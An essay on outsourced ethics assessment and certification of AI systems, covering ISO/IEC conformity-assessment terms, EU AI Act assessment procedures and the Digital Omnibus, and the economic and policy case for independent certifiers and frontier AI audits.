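# Outsourced ethics assessment and certification of AI: the arguments, the precedents and the standards it needs

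## Assessment, certification, accreditation and standards

Ethics assessment of artificial intelligence means judging an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated ethical requirements such as fairness, transparency, human oversight and respect for rights. Developers can do this themselves or give the work to an outside body, which may then issue a certificate. Outside bodies have long checked medical devices and secure hardware. When the European Union regulated AI, it reused much of the regulatory system it had built for physical products.

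Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its customers want to know that the ranking is fair, and the company wants a document to show them. For the document to mean much, a standards body first has to write down what fairness requires of such a tool. An assessor then examines the tool against those requirements. Customers can't easily tell a competent assessor from a careless one, so a national accreditation body examines the assessor. Once the tool is on sale, a public body called the market surveillance authority can investigate it and order it off the market if it breaks the law.

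The accreditation body does not certify the hiring tool. It vouches for the assessor, so a customer who sees an accreditation mark on a fairness certificate is looking at two judgements, by two bodies, about two different things. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, sorts the rules for this chain into five levels:

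- Level 1 holds the rules for accreditation bodies themselves (the standard ISO/IEC 17011).
- Level 2 covers the activities, such as testing or inspection, for which an assessor can seek accreditation.
- Level 3 holds the general rules for carrying out an assessment, for example ISO/IEC 17065 on certifying products.
- Level 4 adds rules for assessors in a particular field, such as ISO/IEC 42006 for those who certify AI management systems.
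- Level 5 is the hiring tool or its maker, with the requirements that they have to meet.

Levels 1 to 4 can all be in good order while level 5 is nearly empty. Susanne Kuch and Raoul Kirmes, who work for Germany's accreditation body, think AI is roughly in that position. They write in *AI Certification* that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place, but that assessors have no agreed quantity to measure for things like bias in a dataset, and no agreed threshold for how much is acceptable.

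### Who assesses, and what they do

The common vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020). It defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object meets specified requirements, and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", whether detailed or general. The object can be a product, a process, a dataset, a person, an organisation or a claim. The standard does not define "conformity" itself.

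That tolerance for general requirements matters a good deal for fairness. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the tool shortlists 150 of the men (30%) and 105 of the women (21%). A woman is then 70% as likely as a man to be shortlisted, so the tool fails a standard that requires at least 80%. Suppose also that 200 of the men and 140 of the women were qualified, and that everyone shortlisted was qualified. Qualified men and qualified women each had a 75% chance of being shortlisted, so the same tool passes a standard that requires equal chances for equally qualified applicants. An assessor whose standard requires only that the tool be "fair" has to choose between these two tests, and nothing in ISO/IEC 17000 settles the choice.

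The vocabulary also sorts assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the maker or owner of the object assesses it, or hires a consultant to do so on its behalf and under its control. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the object, such as an employer that tries out the hiring tool before buying it. ISO/IEC also put consumer organisations in this group, along with regulators that enforce consumer protection law. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

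In this vocabulary, independence is freedom from another organisation's control or authority. Impartiality, a separate property, is objectivity about the outcome, which can be read as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. An assessor paid by the hiring-tool company can be independent of that company and still have a reason to want it to pass.

Four terms for what assessors do are easy to confuse, partly because AI researchers use "audit" for almost any outside examination of a system. The ISO/IEC definitions are narrower, and the right-hand column applies them to the hiring tool.

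| Activity | Meaning in ISO/IEC 17000 | On the hiring tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Determining one or more characteristics by following a procedure | Running a fixed set of applications through the tool and computing shortlisting rates by sex |
| Inspection | Examining the object and determining whether it conforms, with professional judgement where the requirements are general | Going through the training data and judging whether they represent the likely applicants |
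| Audit | Gathering information and evaluating objectively how far the object meets requirements defined beforehand | Checking records and interviewing staff to see whether the company follows its own procedure for bias complaints |
| Certification | Issuing a third-party statement that the object has met the requirements | Signing a certificate for the tool |

Certification therefore comes last and depends on the other activities. Somebody tests, inspects or audits the tool, and somebody reviews the results. The certifier then decides whether the results show that the tool meets the requirements and, if they do, issues a statement of conformity. When a company issues such a statement about its own tool, it is called a "declaration". ISO/IEC add that a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself. After certification, certifiers usually repeat the checks at intervals, which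 is called surveillance, and they can suspend or withdraw the certificate. If a maker retrains its software every few months, a certificate without surveillance would soon describe an outdated version.

Assessors verify a company's claims about events that have already happened and validate its claims about future use. For example, they can verify the claim that last year's version of the tool shortlisted men and women at equal rates. They can only validate the claim that the tool will do so for nurses in Spain next year, by confirming that the claim is plausible for that intended use.

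Kuch and Kirmes write that only an accredited third party may certify, and cite ISO/IEC 17000 for this. But the standard defines certification as third-party attestation, and the definition does not mention accreditation. A consultancy that no accreditation body has examined can therefore sell the hiring company an "AI fairness certificate" and use the word correctly. ISO/IEC also allow an assessor to own the scheme it applies (the set of rules that identifies the requirements and the method), so the consultancy could have written the fairness test as well.

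### Certifying a product, a management system or a person

If the company shows its customers a certificate, their first check should be what the certificate is about.

A product certificate supports the claim that a tool met specified requirements when the certifier assessed it. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the certifier can combine several activities, which Kuch and Kirmes match to the parts of an AI system. They assign inspection and testing to the dataset and the user-facing software, and inspection, testing and validation to the model.

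A management-system certificate concerns the company. The usual standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, and the certifier audits how the company plans, documents, monitors and corrects its AI work. A company can hold this certificate honestly and still sell a hiring tool that disadvantages women, because the auditor checks whether the company has a working process for finding and handling such problems, not whether the process has caught the problem in this tool.

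People can also be certified, under ISO/IEC 17024. Such a certificate could show that the company's lead tester, or the auditor it hired, has certain skills, but it gives no information about the tool either of them worked on.

Kuch and Kirmes nonetheless put most weight on the management system when the model is a "black box" such as a deep neural network. They argue that nobody can yet predict such a model's behaviour well enough to certify it directly, but that a well-run company can control where the model operates, what data go in and, to some degree, what happens to the output. They call management-system certificates "the only trust anchor available" for these models. This is a decent reason to certify the company, but the certificate is not evidence about how the hiring tool ranks applicants, and a customer who reads "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the tool's web page could easily think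 it is.

### The New Legislative Framework

Everything so far could happen without any law, but in the EU the New Legislative Framework makes the chain part of the law. KAN's *Blue Guide updated* explains that legislators adopted this common set of product rules in 2008 to succeed an older system, the New Approach. The framework consists of Regulation 765/2008, which governs accreditation; Decision 768/2008, which contains a menu of assessment procedures; and Regulation 2019/1020, which covers market surveillance and was added later. The Commission worked this last regulation into its official guide to the product rules in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *New EU Blue Guide June 2022*.

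Under the framework, legislators put only broad "essential requirements" into the law. The Commission then asks the European standards organisations, which are private bodies, to write harmonised standards with the technical detail. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

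The EU's AI Act classes most recruitment software as high-risk and obliges the provider to examine its data for possible biases, without fixing a measure of bias. If a cited standard set out how to do this, the company with the hiring tool could follow it and point to it as evidence of compliance. An authority that still doubted the tool would have to show what was wrong. If there is no cited standard, or the company chooses a different one, it has to argue from the wording of the Act that its method was good enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't help much here, since the Commission did not request that standard for the Act. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, dates only from 2026.

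Companies are free to ignore harmonised standards, but *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis on the European approach, describes them as often mandatory in practice.

A product with a presumption of conformity may not have had an outside check. The standard sets out what the product has to satisfy, while the procedures in Decision 768/2008 determine who checks it. These range from module A, in which the manufacturer does all the checking itself, to module G, in which a notified body (an assessor that a member state has designated for the purpose) verifies every single product. In the modules between them, the notified body examines a design, takes random samples or assesses the manufacturer's quality system. CEN-CENELEC note that the AI Act draws on two modules, A and H1. In H1, a notified body assesses both the quality system and the design.

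### How ethics entered the machinery

Product law dealt for most of its history with things like toys that choke and machines that crush fingers. Ethics came to it from a different direction. In 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, and in April 2019, after more than 500 comments on a first draft, the group presented guidelines for AI that would be lawful, ethical and robust. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the seven requirements they contain:

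1. People can make informed decisions and keep oversight of the system.
2. The system is secure, accurate and reliable, and has a fallback if something fails.
3. Its makers protect privacy and look after the quality of the data and access to them.
4. People know that they are dealing with AI, and can get an explanation of its decisions.
5. The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
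6. It benefits society and the environment, future generations included.
7. Somebody answers for its results, outsiders can audit it, and people it harms can get redress.

The group then turned these into a questionnaire. It piloted the questionnaire with over 350 participants, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), and published the final version in July 2020. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, would raise several questions for the hiring company. Did it consider other definitions of fairness before choosing its own? Did it consult the communities affected? Could the tool de-skill the workforce? Did it set up a way to measure energy use and carbon emissions? Can independent third parties audit the system?

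In ISO/IEC terms this is entirely first-party assessment. The experts offered no guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. Companies could add or drop questions as they liked, and Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) pointed out that no scheme let them signal that they had followed the list. Most of the questions are about process, so a company can truthfully answer yes to every "did you consider" and "did you put in place" and still have a biased tool.

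The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), from its legal affairs committee, called ethical guidance a good starting point that could not ensure fair conduct, and attached a complete draft regulation. Under the draft, an independent public authority in each member state would assess every high-risk system and issue a "European certificate of ethical compliance" to those that passed. Makers and users of other systems could apply for one voluntarily. The committee suggested making the certificate a condition for public procurement of high-risk systems, and said schools and universities should aim to use certified systems. It also wanted binding guidelines on the assessment method, recognising early that each of the 27 national authorities might otherwise apply a different test. Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October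 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to its *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020).

The best-known proposal for an official ethics certificate in Europe did not involve private certifiers. It might not count as certification under the ISO/IEC definitions, where regulators that protect consumers are second parties and there is no term for a second party's attestation.

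The Commission proposed the AI Act six months later, in April 2021, without the certificate. Gornet finds that the expert group's work clearly influenced the Act, and several of the seven requirements have counterparts in it, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. But the Act's aims are narrower. The only risks that the provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce are those to health, safety and fundamental rights, although the Act's opening article also mentions democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection.

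The AI Act's requirements leave out most of the sixth requirement, societal and environmental well-being, and much of what Parliament had put under social responsibility and sustainability. Parliament's draft would have had authorities assess each high-risk system's energy consumption, waste and carbon footprint. The Act leaves such matters largely to voluntary codes of conduct. Other laws, such as those on employment or the environment, cover some of them, but an assessor working under the Act has no general duty to consider them. The hiring company could satisfy every requirement for a high-risk system with a tool that leaves recruiters unable to judge a candidate unaided, or that makes applying for work more dispiriting than before. The Act also gives assessors no way to question whether software should rank applicants at all, although the expert group had counted the decision not to use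 a system as part of human oversight.

Fairness is an awkward case because the law covers only part of it. The law protects non-discrimination as a fundamental right, but doesn't tell the company whether to equalise shortlisting rates across all applicants or only across the qualified ones. Gornet finds that such choices tend to be left to the technical standards, whose drafters, wary of making them, have kept the text general.

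## Who must assess an AI system under EU law

Who has to assess a high-risk AI system in the EU depends mostly on the reason it counts as high-risk. The rules are in Article 43 of the AI Act, and a provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) can work through them as four questions:

1. Is the system high-risk? If not, the Act requires no conformity assessment.
2. Does it belong to a product, such as a medical device, that falls under one of the laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I? If so, the provider follows the procedure in that law.
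3. If not, is it one of the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III? Then the provider may assess it alone only after fully applying harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
4. Does it belong to one of the seven other areas in Annex III, such as hiring, education or credit? Then the provider assesses it without a notified body.

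Product law takes precedence over Annex III. Software that reads a patient's emotions from their face to help diagnose depression could be both a medical device and an emotion recognition system. If it is both, its maker follows the medical device procedure. The EU made this precedence explicit in July 2026, when it amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus also rewrote the product route and changed the dates.

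### Dates, and systems already on sale

Providers do not have to do any of this yet. Article 43 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which set out what makes a system high-risk, the requirements it has to meet and the provider's obligations. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027). According to the Omnibus, the delay was due to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

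These dates matter more because of a grace period. If a provider has sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can go on selling the same model without an assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without being assessed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Hiring software changes often, though, so how long a tool can avoid assessment will depend largely on which updates count as significant, and the Omnibus does not define the word.

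### A hiring tool

The tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples for Annex III, lists automated tools for matching and ranking candidates.

Article 6(3) makes an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task and don't materially influence a decision. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It must write down its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to any authority that asks, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement before going to market. The hiring company can't use this exception, because it never covers a system that profiles people, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out, and ranking applicants almost certainly involves profiling. The European Commission also rules out the exception for a similar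 candidate-matching system, because that system's recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

So the company follows the internal control procedure. DATUREX's *Annex VI*, a data protection consultancy's reprint of the annex, lists three checks. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

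The company may do all this even if it has applied no harmonised standard. The tool in the previous section failed one measure of fairness and passed another. Under internal control, the company would choose which measure to use, run the test and decide whether the result was good enough. No outsider has to see the result before customers use the tool, although a market surveillance authority can investigate later.

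Under *Article 43*, the European Commission can extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to hiring and the other self-assessed areas. It would do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra assessments.

### A face-recognition system

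Only some face recognition is high-risk. Annex III covers "remote biometric identification", and the wording in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is therefore outside this category. But software sold for searching a broadcaster's archive for selected public figures is one of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system.

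The company can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to show that the software meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. It must use a notified body if it applied only part of a standard, or if neither standards nor common specifications exist. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body is compulsory only for the restricted part.

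The company could not currently meet the condition. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, and the rest are still in development. The published standard covers quality management, not the requirements for the software itself. Unless the others are published by December 2027, or the Commission adopts common specifications, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. Once the full set is available, a provider that applies it will not need a notified body.

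When there is no agreed standard, the face-recognition company must use an outside assessor, but the hiring company still assesses itself. The case for an outside assessor seems at least as strong for the hiring company.

The face-recognition company may pick any notified body, but must declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, however, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The Commission's AI Office takes charge of assessing some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

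The notified body follows the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. The table compares it with internal control.

| Step | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | The provider verifies its own system against Article 17 | The notified body assesses the system against Article 17 and gives a reasoned decision |
| Technical documentation | The provider examines it to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements | The notified body examines it for the same purpose |
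| Data | No separate step | The notified body gets full access to training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires |
| Tests | No separate step | The notified body can demand more evidence or tests, and runs its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it |
| The model | No separate step | The notified body can get access to the model and its parameters as a last resort |
| Result | The provider declares that the system conforms | The notified body issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons |
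| Later changes | The provider repeats the procedure after a substantial modification | The provider reports relevant changes, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment |
| After approval | The provider monitors the system itself | The notified body audits the provider periodically, can visit its premises and may test the system again |

The notified body receives the model only after it has exhausted "all other reasonable means" of checking conformity, shown that they were insufficient and made a reasoned request. If the training data fall short of the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

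Surveillance is probably the most useful addition in Annex VII. Both procedures require the provider to plan how it will monitor the system in use, but only Annex VII requires a notified body to check later whether the provider followed the plan. The annex requires "periodic audits" without fixing an interval, so two notified bodies could audit similar companies on different schedules.

Either way, a substantial modification triggers a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This is sensible for software that adapts within known limits, but it makes the quality of the first assessment more important, since whoever carries it out is accepting some future versions in advance.

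### A diagnostic device

Software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke is a medical device in its own right. The Medical Devices Regulation puts diagnostic software in class III, its highest class, if a decision based on the output could cause death or irreversible harm. The manufacturer can then choose between two procedures. In one, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. In the other, it examines a representative version of the device (a "type-examination"), and a further procedure is used to check whether the products made afterwards conform to it.

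Because medical device law requires a notified body to assess the software, the software is also high-risk under the AI Act. The manufacturer does not need a second assessment, since the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements during the medical device assessment. Notified bodies that already work under medical device law can check these requirements provisionally, subject to conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

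Assessments may come to cover fewer requirements. The Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that limit AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission may limit the quality management requirements, among others, but the overall level of protection must not fall.

### How product law decides what counts as high-risk

The stroke software had to meet the AI Act's requirements only because it already needed assessment by a notified body under an older law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment.

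In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) tabulated which procedures each product law in Section A allows for each category of product, from toys and lifts to gas appliances. All four work for Germany's accreditation body and may be inclined to favour outside assessment, but anyone can check their table against the laws.

Jacobs and colleagues found that where a product law lets manufacturers assess a product themselves, AI in that product is not high-risk under the AI Act, even if it performs a safety function. Adding AI may well make such a product more dangerous, or dangerous in a new way, but the product stays in the class that legislators chose for it, in most cases before they were considering AI. Jacobs and colleagues point out that, even according to the AI Act's preamble, product law does not deal with risks specific to AI.

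The Omnibus keeps both conditions but narrows them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance optimisation, no longer counts as a safety component. A product is also excluded if it needs a third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. But AI whose failure would endanger people still counts, whatever its maker calls it. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the example of a system that optimises the efficiency of combustion in a household gas appliance, where a fault could produce carbon monoxide.

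The most serious gap that Jacobs and colleagues found concerns custom-made medical devices. Medical device law exempts these from third-party assessment by a notified body, except for class III implants. Software made to order for diagnosis or treatment can therefore be exempt even if it belongs to class III because a wrong decision could kill. Without mandatory third-party assessment, the software isn't high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Unless it is also on the Annex III list, its provider then doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data and human oversight. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably overlooked this.

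The adopted Omnibus does not close the gap. Under its new rule, AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health. That satisfies only one of the two conditions, and the custom-made device still fails the other. The gap is limited in practice because a custom-made device is made to a written prescription for a particular patient. Software sold to hospitals generally, like the stroke detector, is not custom-made in this sense.

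### When standards replace the notified body

Some product laws, such as those covering toys, some radio equipment and some boats, require assessment by a notified body unless the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. On a literal reading of Article 6(1), AI in such a product seems not to be high-risk if the manufacturer uses the standards, because third-party assessment is then not required. Jacobs and colleagues argued that the AI is still high-risk. Article 43(3) sets conditions for using the exemption from third-party assessment with high-risk AI, and those conditions would be pointless if the exemption itself stopped the AI from being high-risk.

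The European Parliament and Council effectively adopted their reading. The new Article 43(3) provides that high-risk status does not take away a manufacturer's choice of procedure, which implies that products with such a choice can contain high-risk AI. It adds that high-risk AI in a safety component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a third-party assessment that product law doesn't require.

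A maker of AI toys may not be able to carry on as before, however, because the same paragraph lets it skip the notified body only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most of those standards don't exist yet. If they are still missing in August 2028, the two provisions will be hard to reconcile, because the toy maker will have done everything that toy law requires and only the AI in its toys will prevent it from assessing them itself. The explicit condition should probably prevail, since the preamble refers to relying on standards to comply with both laws, but a manufacturer could argue otherwise.

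### Checking a product without its maker

Jacobs and colleagues also criticised the procedures that product law applies to AI. Annex VII largely copies module H1, which covers both the company's quality management and the product's design, but they found that module in only two of the product laws, on lifts and cableways. Under the others, manufacturers can often choose a type-examination, in which the notified body examines the product but need not examine the company's quality management. The manufacturers then ensure on their own that production matches the approved type.

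That may be enough for a gas valve, but it is a weaker check on a model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, or one that becomes more biased as its outputs influence the data it learns from. An examiner who sees such a system once learns little about how the company will notice and correct problems two years later. The original Article 43(3) did not solve this, because it added Annex VII's rules on documentation, data and tests to the product procedures but left out those on quality management.

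The Commission's draft of the Omnibus added an assessment of quality management but deleted the rules on documentation and tests. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this only reversed the problem. Under module H, which covers the manufacturer's quality system, a notified body could approve the company without examining its AI.

Their article appeared on 17 July 2026, a week before the final Omnibus, which meets both objections. Article 43(3) now requires an assessment of quality management and applies point 3 of Annex VII, on how to carry it out, and point 5, on surveillance. It also keeps the points on access to data, further tests and access to the model, as well as the rule on retraining. The preamble calls the amendment a "technical correction", but it adds to what must be assessed. When a notified body assesses the stroke software after August 2028, it will have to examine both the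 software's documentation and the manufacturer's quality management, whichever medical-device assessment procedure the manufacturer picks.

Article 43(3) leaves some gaps. It does not bring in point 4.7 of Annex VII, under which the provider reports changes to the notified body, so the product's own law governs changes short of a substantial modification. Annex VII also allows extra tests during surveillance only for systems with a particular certificate, and Article 43(3) leaves out the paragraph under which notified bodies issue it. Read literally, the AI Act therefore gives the auditor who visits the maker of the stroke software no right to test the software again, although medical device law may. And if a toy maker properly relies on standards and has no notified body, it is unclear who would carry out the quality assessment, since Annex VII assigns all of it to a notified body.

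### Machinery

Those improvements do not apply to machinery, because the Omnibus moved it from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Most of the AI Act, including Article 43, does not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission must add equivalents of the AI Act's requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for AI, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to conform to the new requirements.

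Machinery law is better than most at determining which products need an outside assessor. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it requires third-party assessment whenever machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, and this requirement applies even if the manufacturer follows standards. A factory robot that learns when to stop for a nearby worker would therefore need assessment by a notified body.

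But the robot's manufacturer can choose between a type-examination, the verification of each individual machine, and module H. With a type-examination, the notified body can again check the robot without auditing the company. With module H, it can approve the company's quality system without separately examining the robot's AI. The Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management and monitoring after sale, but it does not mention Annex VII or call for new assessment procedures. If the Commission words the quality management requirement strictly enough, a notified body may have to look at the company even during a type-examination. Regular audits afterwards are harder to secure this way, because the Commission's new power covers the requirements a machine must meet, not how often they are checked.

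## The case for independent certification bodies

Under the AI Act, the company that sells the hiring tool will judge the tool's fairness itself. People who would rather give this job to an independent certifier can argue as follows:

1. The developer benefits from a favourable result.
2. The employers who buy the tool can't inspect it, and neither can the applicants it ranks.
3. Without a credible outside signal, buyers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, and the careless ones have lower costs.
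4. Specialists who examine many systems notice problems that a developer familiar only with its own will miss.
5. An independent specialist should therefore examine the tool, and customers should be able to see the result.

A conflict of interest can bias a company's assessment of its own AI even when everyone involved is honest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how launch dates pressure safety teams to test less or sign off early. Assessing fairness also requires choosing a measure, and a company that believes in its product will probably find a test the product passes more convincing than one it fails.

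More disclosure would help buyers, but only up to a point. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have good reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential, and that only an expert can interpret them.

### The signalling argument

Suppose half of all hiring tools are fair and half are biased. Employers would pay €50,000 a year for a fair tool and €20,000 for a biased one. A fair tool costs its maker €40,000 a year per customer because it needs better data and testing, while a biased one costs €15,000.

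Employers who can't tell carefully made tools from biased ones will offer the average, €35,000. At that price the careful makers lose €5,000 on every sale and leave the market. Employers then realise that only biased tools are left, and the price drops to €20,000. Economists call this adverse selection. Brundage and colleagues think the market for advanced AI is prone to it because less cautious developers can make the same safety claims while spending less.

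If a certifier charges makers €5,000 a year per customer and never passes a biased tool, a certified tool sells for €50,000. That leaves its maker €5,000 after the fee and other costs, so the careful makers stay in the market.

But the certifier has to be quite strict. If it passes half of the biased tools, every careless maker has a reason to apply, and a third of the certified tools will be biased. Employers who know this will pay only €40,000 for a certified tool, less than the €45,000 it costs a careful maker to build and certify one. With these numbers, careful makers leave the market again once the certifier passes more than one biased tool in five. The companies it examines also pay its fees, so its strictness can't be taken for granted.

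The example also assumes that employers want a fair tool. Some do, if only because discrimination law applies to them. Others may care mostly about speed and price, and the applicants, who have the most to lose, don't choose the tool. I expect a voluntary certificate to work better for qualities buyers want for themselves, such as security, than for fairness to other people. This is probably the best reason to make outside assessment compulsory. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that markets are enough, because some developers see a short-term advantage in cutting corners and others hardly sell to businesses.

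Supporters of independent certification argue that a specialist auditor who works with several developers can compare them and pass on fixes that work. They acknowledge that confidential information might leak from one client to another. Some of their best evidence that outsiders find problems comes from the British and American government institutes that test models before release, but this evidence supports outside testing in general more than private certifiers in particular.

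### What the proponents ask for

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), through which employers, workers and civil society groups advise the EU institutions, proposed the most extensive requirements. In September 2021 it recommended mandatory third-party assessment for all high-risk AI and a way for people to complain and get redress. It also wanted the AI Act to include every requirement in the 2019 ethics guidelines. A notified body would then have had to examine even the hiring tool's effects on society and the environment. Assessors have much less basis for judging those effects than for judging accuracy.

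*Compliance with AI-rules* (2022), from vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, makes milder demands. It proposed that providers of Annex III systems should have to involve an outside body unless the system complied with all relevant harmonised standards, in which case they could choose. Legislators adopted a similar rule for biometric systems, but vzbv's version would also have covered the hiring tool. vzbv also asked for lower fees for small providers, so that they could afford an outside assessment and use it to win consumers' trust.

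In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) want the German government to press for compulsory audits before systems go on sale. The Commission would use its power under Article 43 to extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other areas where providers assess their own systems. Outside auditors would then reassess systems periodically, because the systems and their surroundings change. For example, a credit-scoring model can drift as the economy shifts, and new slurs can appear after a hate-speech filter is trained. A central register would make the results available to authorities, affected people and, where appropriate, the public.

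Their definition of a third party includes researchers, journalists and affected communities as well as accredited assessors. The legal route they propose doesn't fit this definition very well, since extending Annex VII would bring in only notified bodies.

Berendt and colleagues argue that internal checks fail, and cite as evidence a welfare-fraud system in Rotterdam that disproportionately targeted people on low incomes and the hiring software of the American company Workday. In the Workday case, a court had conditionally certified an age-discrimination claim, which lets other applicants join a collective action but does not decide whether the software discriminated. Berendt and colleagues describe the case as if the court had established a disparate impact. Rotterdam is the better example, but journalists exposed the problem there, and it is hard to know whether a certifier hired by the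 city would have done the same.

### General-purpose models and the EU code

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with them. While the code was still in draft, Soder and Oueslati argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025) that it should require outside assessment by default, exempting only developers that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. Soder works at interface, a European think tank, and Oueslati at The Future Society.

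Anyone who tests a general-purpose model has a lot of discretion over the method, which makes it easy to bias the result. An outside assessment would also give start-ups information that they lack the bargaining power to demand. A car manufacturer can insist that its suppliers get certified, but a start-up that builds on a large company's model usually has to accept the terms it is offered.

Their historical examples are weaker. They cite Enron and Wirecard to show why internal testing isn't enough, but both companies had outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues use the same two scandals to warn about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

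The final code came close to what Soder and Oueslati wanted. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations, including after release, at least where they can find qualified assessors. A developer can avoid this commitment by not signing. Meta and the Chinese developers were among the companies that had not signed in January 2026.

### Who would earn money from this

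The Weizenbaum paper has nine authors, two of whom work for TÜV Informationstechnik. The companies in Germany's TÜV association earn their money from testing, inspection and certification, and compulsory assessment of hiring, education and credit systems would give them a large new market. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Others work for UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products, and for the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account.

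Support for independent certification also comes from bodies that would not collect assessment fees, including the EESC and vzbv, though these two disagree about how much should be compulsory. Financial interest matters more when proponents estimate how well assessors would do the job, because they are vouching for themselves or their colleagues.

### What a frontier audit would look like

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed account of how outside assessment could work. Their account covers "frontier" AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. They define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. This definition of an audit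 is broader than ISO/IEC's because it includes testing the models.

The audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Their list doesn't include discrimination, and they deliberately leave out slower effects such as people losing skills. Their work is more useful for deciding how to examine a company than for deciding which ethical requirements it should meet.

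They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risk. A developer may have a well-controlled public chatbot and a riskier model that only its staff use. It may also change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so that customers get a different system from the one tested. Safe components can become unsafe when combined. A company can also protect its public product well while leaving the model itself easy to steal.

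Auditors might need access to the model's internal parameters, versions without safety guardrails, incident reports and meeting notes, and they might need to interview staff. They could work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers to protect its secrets. The developer shouldn't be able to watch the tests, because it could then train the model to pass them.

An auditor gets more or less of this depending on the "AI Assurance Level". The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

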